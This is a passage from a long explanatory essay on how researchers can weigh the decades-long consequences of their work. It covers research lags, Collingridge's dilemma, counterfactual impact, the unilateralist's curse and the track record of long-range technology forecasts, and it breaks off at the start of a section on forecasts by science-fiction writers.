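# How researchers can judge the long-run consequences of their work when effects take decades

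## Why do the effects of research often arrive after the researcher has moved on?

The effects of research can take decades or longer to arrive, and by then the researchers have often retired or turned to other problems. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before engineers used them to encrypt messages, and physicists worked out how electrons move in solids decades before the first computer chip. When the lag between a result and its effects in the world is long, researchers who care about consequences have to choose projects and decide what to publish before they can observe what their work does.

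The problem occurs in all of science. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have particular reason to think about it, because a method that a few of them developed in the 1980s now underlies products with hundreds of millions of users, and many in the field expect much larger effects to follow.

### From backpropagation to today's products

Backpropagation is a procedure for training a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It measures the error in the network's answer, then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each connection contributed. Each connection then shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Paul Werbos described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986 with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

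Their demonstrations were tiny. One network learned who was related to whom in two small family trees. These results showed that a network can form useful internal categories that no programmer has specified. No computer of the day could run a network with millions of times more connections, so the researchers could not know how the procedure would behave at that scale, and they warned that it might settle on a poor solution. Anyone speculating in 1986 about machines that see and read had no good way to tell whether this method would lead to them, or whether the rule-based programs that then attracted most of the money would do so first.

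In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten zip codes. By 1998 a commercial system built on that work was reading several million bank checks a day. A researcher assessing the work then would have seen a modest clerical tool, and many in the field had already moved to other methods.

The deep-learning results of 2012 depended on a large stock of labeled pictures and on graphics chips, both of which came from outside this line of work. Fei-Fei Li's group began to publish the pictures in 2009 as ImageNet. Computer-game players had paid for the development of the chips, which scientists could program easily from about 2007. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used two gaming cards to train a network with 60 million adjustable numbers on 1.2 million images. In the annual ImageNet contest, the network's five best guesses all missed the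 correct label for 15.3 percent of images, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Rumelhart had died the year before. From 2012 the surviving authors could reasonably expect rapid change in anything that depends on recognizing images, including surveillance and driving, but little in the result pointed to programs that hold a conversation.

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design they tested mainly on translating English into German and French. OpenAI built GPT-3 on it in 2020. By then some misuses could be foreseen, and the GPT-3 paper listed disinformation and phishing among the likely ones. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, thirty-six years after the 1986 paper on backpropagation. The assistants and coding agents of 2026 still learn by that method.

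At each date, then, researchers could partly see the next step but not the one after it. This is also the lineage that succeeded, and a researcher in 1986 saw it alongside others that looked just as promising but came to little.

### What stands between a result and its effects

Part of the delay occurs because a result often has to be combined with other discoveries before it is useful. In the 1960s, a US Defense Department study called Project Hindsight compared new weapon systems with the ones they had replaced. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* (1967) that the improvement came from many innovations working together, and that only about 10 percent of these existed when engineers designed the earlier system, 10 to 20 years before. Similarly, Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes important papers in basic physics that lay unused for decades until a new experimental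 technique revived them. Such later advances are hard to foresee just by thinking harder, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made much of it.

The effects of research also depend on other people, who have to notice a result, think it worth pursuing and find money for it, often for a purpose its author never considered. Hove and Gowen (1979), in *Retrospective Study of Selected DoD Materials and Structures Research and Development Programs*, repeat two examples from the Hindsight files. Metallurgists developed a vacuum-melting technique for titanium and uranium, which steelmakers then adopted almost unchanged. The Navaho missile never entered service, yet the Hindsight teams traced inertial navigation, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuel rocket engines in later missiles, aircraft and submarines back to it. An engineer who judged the work on Navaho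 by the missile's fate would have concluded that it had no consequences.

Finally, society has to adopt the invention, which often means reorganizing work around it. The economic historian Paul David described the classic case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Owners had laid out their factories around a central steam engine and its shafts. The large gains came when they built new factories around small motors, which the motor's inventors could not control.

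### How long are the lags?

Project Hindsight was the first large attempt to measure these delays. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, launched it in 1965, largely to satisfy Congress that the department was getting its money's worth. Teams of specialists examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines and a transport aircraft. For each one, they identified science or technology that its predecessor had lacked and traced it back to "events", meaning the conception of a new idea and the first work to test it. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 events, all from after the Second World War. Basic research commissioned to solve a particular problem was used in a weapon about nine years after its conception. Some research done simply to extend knowledge took 20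 years or more.

Sherwin and Isenson classed 9 percent of the events as science and 91 percent as technology, and traced only 0.3 percent to undirected science. They found that even highly applied work often needed 5 to 10 years before engineers could combine it with other work.

Supporters of basic research were unhappy with this, and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of that research in the United States, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five civilian innovations as far back as possible: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for studying chemical reactions). The history of ferrites, for example, went back to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism in 1864, the discovery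 of X-rays in 1895 and Heisenberg's quantum account of magnetism in 1928. TRACES classed about 70 percent of the events it identified as "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, and this work peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The study concluded that all five innovations began with nonmission research.

The two careful studies reached opposite conclusions about basic research mostly because they measured different things. The Hindsight teams counted nothing from before 1945, which excluded Maxwell's work however important it was. They also studied upgrades, and an improved missile draws on recent engineering in a way that the first electron microscope could not. Finally, they gave every event equal weight, so in the list that Hove and Gowen reprint, the transistor counts the same as a better antifouling paint for the cases of sea mines.

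Motives probably mattered too. Hove and Gowen, who worked at a defense research institute, write that Hindsight was meant to show that military research was necessary and a good investment, and that "perhaps not surprisingly" it did. They thought TRACES was obviously meant to refute Hindsight, and they found some of its five cases odd choices when the jet engine and the semiconductor were available.

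These differences account for most of the contradiction. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. The Hindsight office also doubted that people who wanted a smaller amplifier but knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. A third study from the period, by the Materials Advisory Board, followed ten materials from the first scientific findings into use. According to Hove and Gowen, this took between 10 and 55 years, with an average of 25.

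All three are limited because they start from a success and work backwards. Hindsight deliberately left out failures, partly because it is hard to define a failed piece of research. The figures therefore measure the lag only for research that turned out to matter. Researchers cannot use them at the start to estimate how likely a given result is to matter.

*The dual frontier* (2017), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, used citations to link 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance one, a paper cited by that paper is at distance two, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80 percent connected forward to a later patent, and 61 percent of patents connected back to a paper. The usual distance was two to four steps. Computer science papers were close to patents and mathematics papers were far from them, which suggests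 that researchers in the two fields face quite different problems in foreseeing the effects of their work.

The 80 percent figure needs care because patent citations exist mainly to define an invention's legal scope and are an incomplete record of what the inventor used. A chain of four citations is even weaker evidence that the invention depended on the paper. The distance also counts citation steps, not years, and patents do not measure harm or benefit.

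The extreme cases are papers that nobody notices for decades. Bibliometricians call them sleeping beauties. The name comes from Anthony van Raan, who in 2004 used fixed thresholds for the length and depth of the sleep and found about 0.01 percent of papers in a given year to qualify, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, dropped the thresholds and scored 22 million papers from more than a century. Their measure draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and adds up how far the paper falls below the line on the way:

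B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from publication to the peak year

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. A paper whose citations climb steadily scores zero. A paper first cited ten years after publication, with 20 citations that year, scores 90. If those 20 citations come after fifty years instead, it scores 490.

The scores ran continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no gap separating a special class, and long delays in recognition were more common than earlier work had suggested. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, the origin of a technique now standard in machine learning, won wide recognition only in 2002. Pacific Standard's *The Sleeping Beauties of Science* points out that this was 66 years after his death. Even well-known authors have had papers recognized late. The researchers found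 no way to predict when interest in a paper would revive, according to IUB Newsroom, their university's news service.

A paper that has been neglected for a long time will usually stay neglected. Filippo Radicchi, one of the four, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a paper with no citations after ten years to remain uncited. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being recognized falls rapidly the longer it is neglected. But the exceptions include work with real uses that nobody could have picked out in advance. In *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, van Raan reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were oriented toward applications.

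### Judgment without feedback

Long lags would matter less if researchers could learn to allow for them, but people acquire good judgment only under fairly specific conditions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition, set out the conditions they agreed on in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. With that much practice, the forecaster can notice that rain follows only half of their 70 percent forecasts, and adjust.

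Scientists get quick feedback on some of their judgments. An experiment works or fails within weeks, and referees respond within months. Recognition by other scientists takes longer. ITIF's *Government Funding the Unsung Hero of Innovation and Progress* (2025) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that citations to scientific articles peak after eight years, compared with three for patents. Effects on society can take several decades, so a researcher may see one or two completed cases in a career. Even then the feedback is unclear, because hundreds of other contributions also shaped the outcome and the researcher cannot see what would have happened without their own.

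Early signs can also mislead. The Hindsight teams found that 67 percent of the new knowledge that weapon designers needed was available before they needed it. Hove and Gowen note that this work would not have looked worth its cost if anyone had judged it at the time. Colleagues were not a reliable guide either. When the teams looked into important scientific contributions from outside the group of recognized experts, they commonly found that the researcher's peers had known of the work and disagreed sharply about its merit, and that the researcher had left the group and found new funding.

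Even short-range forecasts were wrong surprisingly often. The Defense Department began work on the Bullpup missile, the C-141 aircraft and the Lance missile after assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. The record of events showed otherwise, and for Lance about 41 percent of the recorded events came after development had started. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributed the errors to overly optimistic extrapolation, since more advanced systems required engineers to extrapolate further beyond their experience. These specialists were making technical judgments a few years ahead. Judging the social effects of a result over thirty years is much harder, and there is little record of forecasts at that range.

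### Collingridge's dilemma and his answer to it

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, because the harms take time to appear. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". This happens through what Collingridge called entrenchment, as firms, users and other technologies come to depend on the technology as it is.

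Many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to look ahead earlier and involve more people. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), argue that most of them have overlooked his answer to it. Collingridge thought that decision-makers should expect to be wrong, and should therefore prefer "corrigible" technologies, whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix. He favored options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice proves mistaken, and systems of many small units over a few large ones. He also wanted to keep several options open at once to avoid reliance on a single technology. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He accepted that small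 units sacrifice economies of scale in return for flexibility.

He observed that energy planners make high forecasts of demand to avoid shortages, then build large power stations to match. The plentiful supply encourages people to use more electricity, which makes the forecast appear to have been right. In this kind of "hedging circle", a planner can see forecasts apparently confirmed for decades without learning anything about what would have happened if they had built less.

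Collingridge thought that knowing how similar past decisions had turned out could prevent the worst mistakes, even when nobody could predict much about the technology at hand. He urged that the people a technology affects should have a say, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify them in advance or how they would prevail against powerful interests. He also recognized that competition between firms or nations narrows the options and weakens criticism, which is a serious obstacle in highly competitive fields.

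His remedy also fits some kinds of research better than others. He was writing about power stations and aircraft, which an owner can modify or close. A published idea is much harder to correct, because nobody can withdraw it once others have read it. The same is true of a trained AI model once its developer has posted the files online for anyone to copy. A model that runs only on the developer's own computers is easier to correct, since the developer can change or withdraw it. For researchers, the advice therefore applies most strongly before publication, when they are choosing what to release and in what form.

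### Is AI still a slow field?

For most of its history, AI research took as long to have an effect as anything in the Hindsight files. The line of work based on backpropagation took about 25 years to produce its first striking results and another decade to reach the general public. Since about 2020, research has often gone from paper to product in months. Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, a faster way of running transformers, in May 2022, and the widely used programming library PyTorch included it by March 2023. In March 2022, OpenAI published a paper on how it had used human ratings to train a model to follow instructions, and ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, appeared that November. OpenAI was already selling access to instruction-following models before the paper came out.

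Long lags still occur, but any list of recent lags contains only short ones because the long ones have not finished yet. If a result from 2026 becomes important in 2045, no one can count it today. The quick cases are also mostly improvements to systems that people were already using. Hindsight studied the same situation and also found recent applied work to be decisive. New approaches have continued to take longer. In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, and popular image generators based on them arrived in 2022.

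The lag between a product and its wider effects has changed much less. Millions of people tried ChatGPT within weeks, but reorganizing a hospital or a school system around it can take far longer, as it did for David's factories to reorganize around electricity. Laws and professional habits also change slowly. If AI shifts power between workers and employers, or between governments, the size and even the direction of the shift may stay unclear for years or decades. AI could spread faster than electricity did, since most of its users already own the hardware. That would shorten this lag, but it would still be much longer than the few months that now separate many papers from products.

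AI researchers therefore get feedback on some of their judgments and almost none on others. They can now often find out within a year or two whether a method works at scale, who picks it up, and how people first misuse it. A researcher who writes down predictions about these questions can get better at making them. Predicting which later discoveries a new idea will combine with is still as hard as it was in 1986. The answer to whether the work leaves society better or worse off also still comes too late to improve anyone's judgment.

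Kahneman and Klein used the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and who often cannot tell which are which. An AI researcher with a good record of predicting which methods will succeed may sincerely but wrongly believe that they can also predict the social consequences.

Collingridge's dilemma also gets worse when research reaches products sooner. Companies and users can come to depend on a system within a year or two, but its effects on employment or politics still take as long to appear as they used to, so the system may become hard to change before anyone knows much about what needs changing. However, the people who built it are more likely to still be working on it when the first harms appear. Rumelhart died before it was clear what backpropagation could do, whereas someone who published a training method in 2022 could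 be working on its successor by the time complaints came in.

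## If one researcher had not done the work, what would have changed?

Geoffrey Hinton lived to see what backpropagation led to. In May 2023, at 75, he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. According to Fortune (2023), he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

The excuse is partly a factual claim about the counterfactual effect of his work, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If someone else would soon have made the same discovery, he changed little by making it first. The same reasoning applies to benefits, so a scientist who uses it to disown the harm has to give up most of the credit too.

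### How often do two people make the same discovery?

Sociologists have long collected "multiples", discoveries that several people made independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Their examples (some reprinted in The Technium) include the discovery of sunspots in 1611 by observers in Italy, Germany, Holland and England. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it.

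The sociologist Robert Merton, who studied 264 cases, proposed in 1961 that all discoveries are in principle made independently by more than one person, and that the ones made only once need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). A discovery may look unique just because rivals heard about it and stopped. Merton pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished, so rivals could not hear of them and stop. Other people did find the same things, though sometimes much later. Cavendish had worked out the relation between voltage and current, now called Ohm's law, by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

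Merton called his own hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", a phrase quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014). This is a weakness, because a believer can always respond to a lone discovery by saying that somebody else would have made it eventually. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton also admitted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. Lists of multiple discoveries therefore cannot show how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely, and they leave out every discovery that nobody made.

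That omission could be large. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, two men reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three men in 61, which is close to the 179 pairs and 51 trios in Merton's list. But nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. Merton's list is therefore consistent with scientists missing more than a third of the discoveries within their reach.

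However, some discoveries are easier to reach than others. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) checked Merton's list, a later list of 1,434 cases, and a set of 12,564 influential papers. They found that a few discoveries had far more independent discoverers than this kind of random picking would produce, but still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Their test for the papers is loose, though, because it counts two papers as the same discovery if both displaced the same earlier paper, and two quite different ideas can do that.

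Researchers get a better estimate of how common independent discovery is when they start with a whole field instead of the famous cases. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several such estimates. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists in 1966, and 63 percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2 percent said this had already happened to their current project. Assuming the typical project was half finished, Clancy puts the risk of being beaten to a result at about 2.5 percent per project. These figures rely on self-reports, and scientists may not have heard of every rival.

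Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, could observe rival teams directly. Biologists who work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein upload it to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential for two to six months, until publication. If two teams upload the same or a very similar protein during that time, they almost certainly worked independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

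They also asked 822 of these biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 27 percent, but the true figure was about 3 percent. Scientists who say that somebody else was about to do the same work may therefore be sincere but wrong.

The 5 percent figure covers only close finishes, so it leaves out the team that would have started two years later if the protein had still been unsolved. Hill and Stein chose this field because its questions have one right answer, which makes it easy to tell when two teams have found the same thing. In AI, it is often hard to tell whether two methods are the same discovery.

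Clancy uses the rates of close finishes to estimate how long an abandoned idea would go unpublished. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the chance that nobody does falls to 12 percent. He thinks a rate of around 10 percent is plausible for important ideas, because they attract more people. In the Protein Data Bank, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

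Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, found much higher rates among famous inventions. Of about 190 from 1800 to 1970, 105 involved some kind of multiple effort, and in 72 cases more than one inventor succeeded or came close. He had to judge for himself which inventors had worked independently, and his results don't show how common multiple invention is in ordinary work.

This evidence supports the excuse for work that many people can see is important, but not for most other work. Clancy thinks science could most easily miss ideas whose importance becomes clear only later, since few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried because his list includes some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiples is still high. But he did not count such inventions separately. Lemley adds in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that the rare inventions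 with only one inventor often came from an accident or an experimental mistake that rivals would have had no particular reason to repeat.

The Cold War provides some evidence on how long such gaps can last, because it kept American and Soviet mathematicians partly apart for decades. Clancy quotes Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America likely to know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on problems like it.

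### How good is Hinton's excuse?

Several researchers discovered backpropagation independently. Paul Werbos described it in 1974, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each described versions in 1985, so the procedure would almost certainly have been available without Hinton. Other researchers were probably close to the 2012 image-recognition result too. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland were already winning image contests in 2011 with neural networks trained on graphics chips.

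The years in between are harder to judge. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of the New Yorker says that Hinton kept working on the technology when nobody thought it would work. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, but few people were working on it, and when a field is that small, someone else is least likely to do the same work. Its importance was not obvious either. Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton in 1983, writes that the power of today's language models was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach, and doubts that even Hinton saw all of it. Without him, deep learning would probably still have arrived, perhaps some years later, though nobody can say how many.

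### What is an earlier date worth?

If a result would have come anyway, the simplest estimate of what a researcher changed is:

counterfactual effect = time by which the result came earlier × yearly benefit or harm

Suppose a team publishes a test for a disease, and hospitals that use it save 2,000 lives a year. If a rival would have published the same test six months later, the team's work saved 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 lives. The test saves 60,000 lives over thirty years, so the team is responsible for less than 2 percent of the total. The calculation is the same for harm. A technique that helps criminals steal $400 million a year costs their victims an extra $200 million if it appears six months early.

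The yearly figure is hard to choose because most technologies spread slowly. If the test arrives six months earlier, every later stage of its adoption also comes six months earlier. By any future date, patients will therefore have had six extra months of the test at the level of use it has reached by then. To value the advance, the team would need to know how widely hospitals will use the test decades later, which it cannot know when the lag is so long.

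The effects of an early result can also depend on things that arrive later, as those of backpropagation depended on labeled pictures and graphics chips. If Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had published six months later, the pictures and chips would have arrived when they did, and the breakthrough would probably still have come in 2012. But someone who supplies the last missing piece six months sooner can bring the effects forward by the full six months.

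Researchers should also average over the possible delays rather than use only the most likely one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the rival publishes six months later, and a 20 percent chance that nobody does for 20 years. The average delay is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.4 years, and the expected number of lives saved is 8,800, compared with 1,000 for a six-month delay. The less likely case accounts for 8,000 of the 8,800.

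### When more than the date changes

The rival would often have produced something a little different, and the difference can last. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the rival would have produced the same thing, with the same consequences. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in logic. Church used a notation for functions, and Turing used an imaginary machine. Li and colleagues point out that Church's approach could have become dominant.

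In engineering, early choices can limit an industry's later ones for decades because people build on what already exists. Economists call this path dependence. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines in the early 1950s, and companies then used that experience to build civilian power stations. Most nuclear plants still use water-cooled designs. An engineer who had made a different reactor practical first might have had a large and lasting effect, even if nuclear power had arrived in the same year.

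It can also matter who gets a technology first. A six-month lead makes little difference for most products, but it could decide a war, which is why some physicists tried to keep their work on nuclear fission secret from Germany. A company with the same lead may sign up customers who then find it expensive to leave.

Founders also influence how other people use their work. In 1993 the physics laboratory CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, while the University of Minnesota began to charge some users of Gopher, a rival system for finding documents online. A different inventor of the web might well have charged for it. Early norms do not always last. Hill and Stein describe an honor system that discouraged early protein researchers from taking on each other's projects but broke down as the field grew.

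A scientist who enters a crowded field because "somebody else would do it anyway" may barely change when a discovery is made, but can still do harm by giving competitors another reason to hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that more promising proteins attracted more competition, and that teams finished these projects faster and did worse work on them. They estimated the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

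The formula works worst for irreversible events, because they have no steady yearly harm to multiply. Suppose that, six months before a vaccine is ready, a laboratory publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous. If there is a 1 percent chance that somebody uses it in that time and kills a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000. Publishing the same paper after the vaccine is ready could lead to far fewer deaths. Here the effect depends on what protection exists when the result appears, so the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the number of months.

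### Deciding alone and deciding together

Replaceability also affects whether to publish. Suppose ten research groups independently reach the same result, and publishing it would be harmful. Each group is careful and well-meaning, but has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the result safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 percent. With twenty groups, it would be 88 percent.

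*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. When any one of several people can take a step alone, and each acts on their own judgment, the step happens more often than it should, even if all of them want only the common good, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The 65 percent figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed safety study, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the risk is closer to that of a single group.

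If one of the ten groups resolves never to publish, the chance that at least one of the other nine will publish is still 61 percent, so the group has lowered the risk by only four percentage points. Hinton's excuse is partly sound, because when many others can take the same step, refusing alone mostly delays it, although the delay may be valuable if people use it to prepare. But the other nine groups can reason in the same way, and if all ten publish because somebody else would have, the harm happens even though each was right about the others.

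An agreement between the groups is far more effective than one group refusing alone. If they agree that nobody publishes until at least two of them judge the result safe, the risk falls from 65 to 26 percent. If three must agree, it falls to 7 percent, and if a majority must, to about 1 in 7,000. When many groups are capable of the work, a lone refusal is less useful and a joint decision is more useful. The agreement has to include every group, because the risk is at least 10 percent if even one stays outside it.

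Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. EA Forum (2022) describes several ways to follow it. People can adopt a formal procedure for making the decision, discuss the step before anyone takes it, or make a habit of deferring to each other. Deference can work even without a meeting. If a group knows that nine others have had the same result for a year and kept quiet, it has some evidence that its own judgment is too optimistic.

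Requiring agreement can also block good work. If the result is harmless and useful, but each of the ten groups has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, giving every group a veto creates a 65 percent chance of suppressing it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle on historical grounds, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support the principle. The history of science offers some evidence for this objection. The Project Hindsight teams found that colleagues had often disagreed sharply about the merit of important work, and Hinton might never have continued with neural networks if he had needed most of his field to approve.

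Researchers therefore have a much stronger reason to decide together whether to release a dangerous result that nobody could take back than to decide together what to study. Even then, the groups have to know about each other, and competition gives them reasons to stay quiet. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never share their findings before a journal publishes them.

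## How accurate are forecasts made ten to thirty years ahead?

To estimate the value of getting a result earlier, a researcher has to guess how people will use it decades from now. Many people have published forecasts that far ahead, and some are now old enough to check. Published hit rates for technology forecasts range from 3 percent to more than 75 percent. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the spread comes from differences in how evaluators scored the forecasts.

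### Why is the record so hard to read?

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of past long-range forecasts because the foundation wanted to know how far to trust its own. He explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) why he learned little from that record.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Others that year expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, that forecast is right or wrong depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

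Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true figure, but the two disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they were 50 percent sure of each, but badly if they were 90 percent sure. Words such as "likely" are too vague to replace a number. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance", and the phrase's author later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

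Finally, judging a forecaster's skill requires comparing the hit rate with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a simple extension of the existing trend. Anyone can score 100 percent by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser seldom found a baseline. He also found that the organizers of even the most famous forecasting exercises had apparently never gone back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

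Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but he advises against drawing any major conclusion from the results. One problem is that the analysts treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1978 forecast said that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was close, at 58.5 percent, but the analysts counted the forecast as a failure, five years out, because the rate had already passed 55 percent in 1985.

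### What have people found when they checked?

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is probably the most famous work of professional futurology. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-highest score. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 percent met that standard. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

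Kahn and Wiener were almost certainly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. That statement is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favor, or 83 percent. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have thought each item on the main list more likely than that, and fewer than half of the main list's items came true.

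The most favorable result is for forecasts of military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works of the 1990s and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments of the forecasts, and Kott and Perconti settled the disagreements. In a later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at 76 percent or better, depending on the definition of accuracy.

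Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as right if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or begun to use one experimentally. They didn't require that an army had adopted it, because they wanted to separate technical progress from politics, and armies often wait for a war before they buy. They were strict about wording, however. They deleted the forecasters' hedges and turned "possible, if research succeeds" into a plain prediction.

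Kott and Perconti had no baseline for comparison, though, and some of these forecasts may have been fairly easy. They note that a major weapon takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, often after a decade or more of basic research. So a well-informed writer in 1995 could have known about early work on many of the weapons of 2020.

They also describe an earlier study by Fye and colleagues (2013), which found that 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those for eleven years or more. Fye's team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1995 for 2020 would have had to come true between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If the technology appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail Fye's test but pass Kott and Perconti's.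 The gap between Fye's 14 percent and Kott and Perconti's 76 percent therefore comes from different tests as well as different forecasters, and predicting when something will happen is much harder than predicting that it will exist by some date.

Results outside technology are scarce. Kott and Perconti cite one group that predicted in 1981 whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years. The group got 13 right. Somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the group probably had some skill, but 18 questions are too few to show how much.

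### Why do two readers of the futurists' record disagree?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to check how accurate the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had been. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people are hopeless at predicting so far ahead. He chose these writers because they thought seriously about technology but were famous for their fiction, so their reputations did not depend on having been right.

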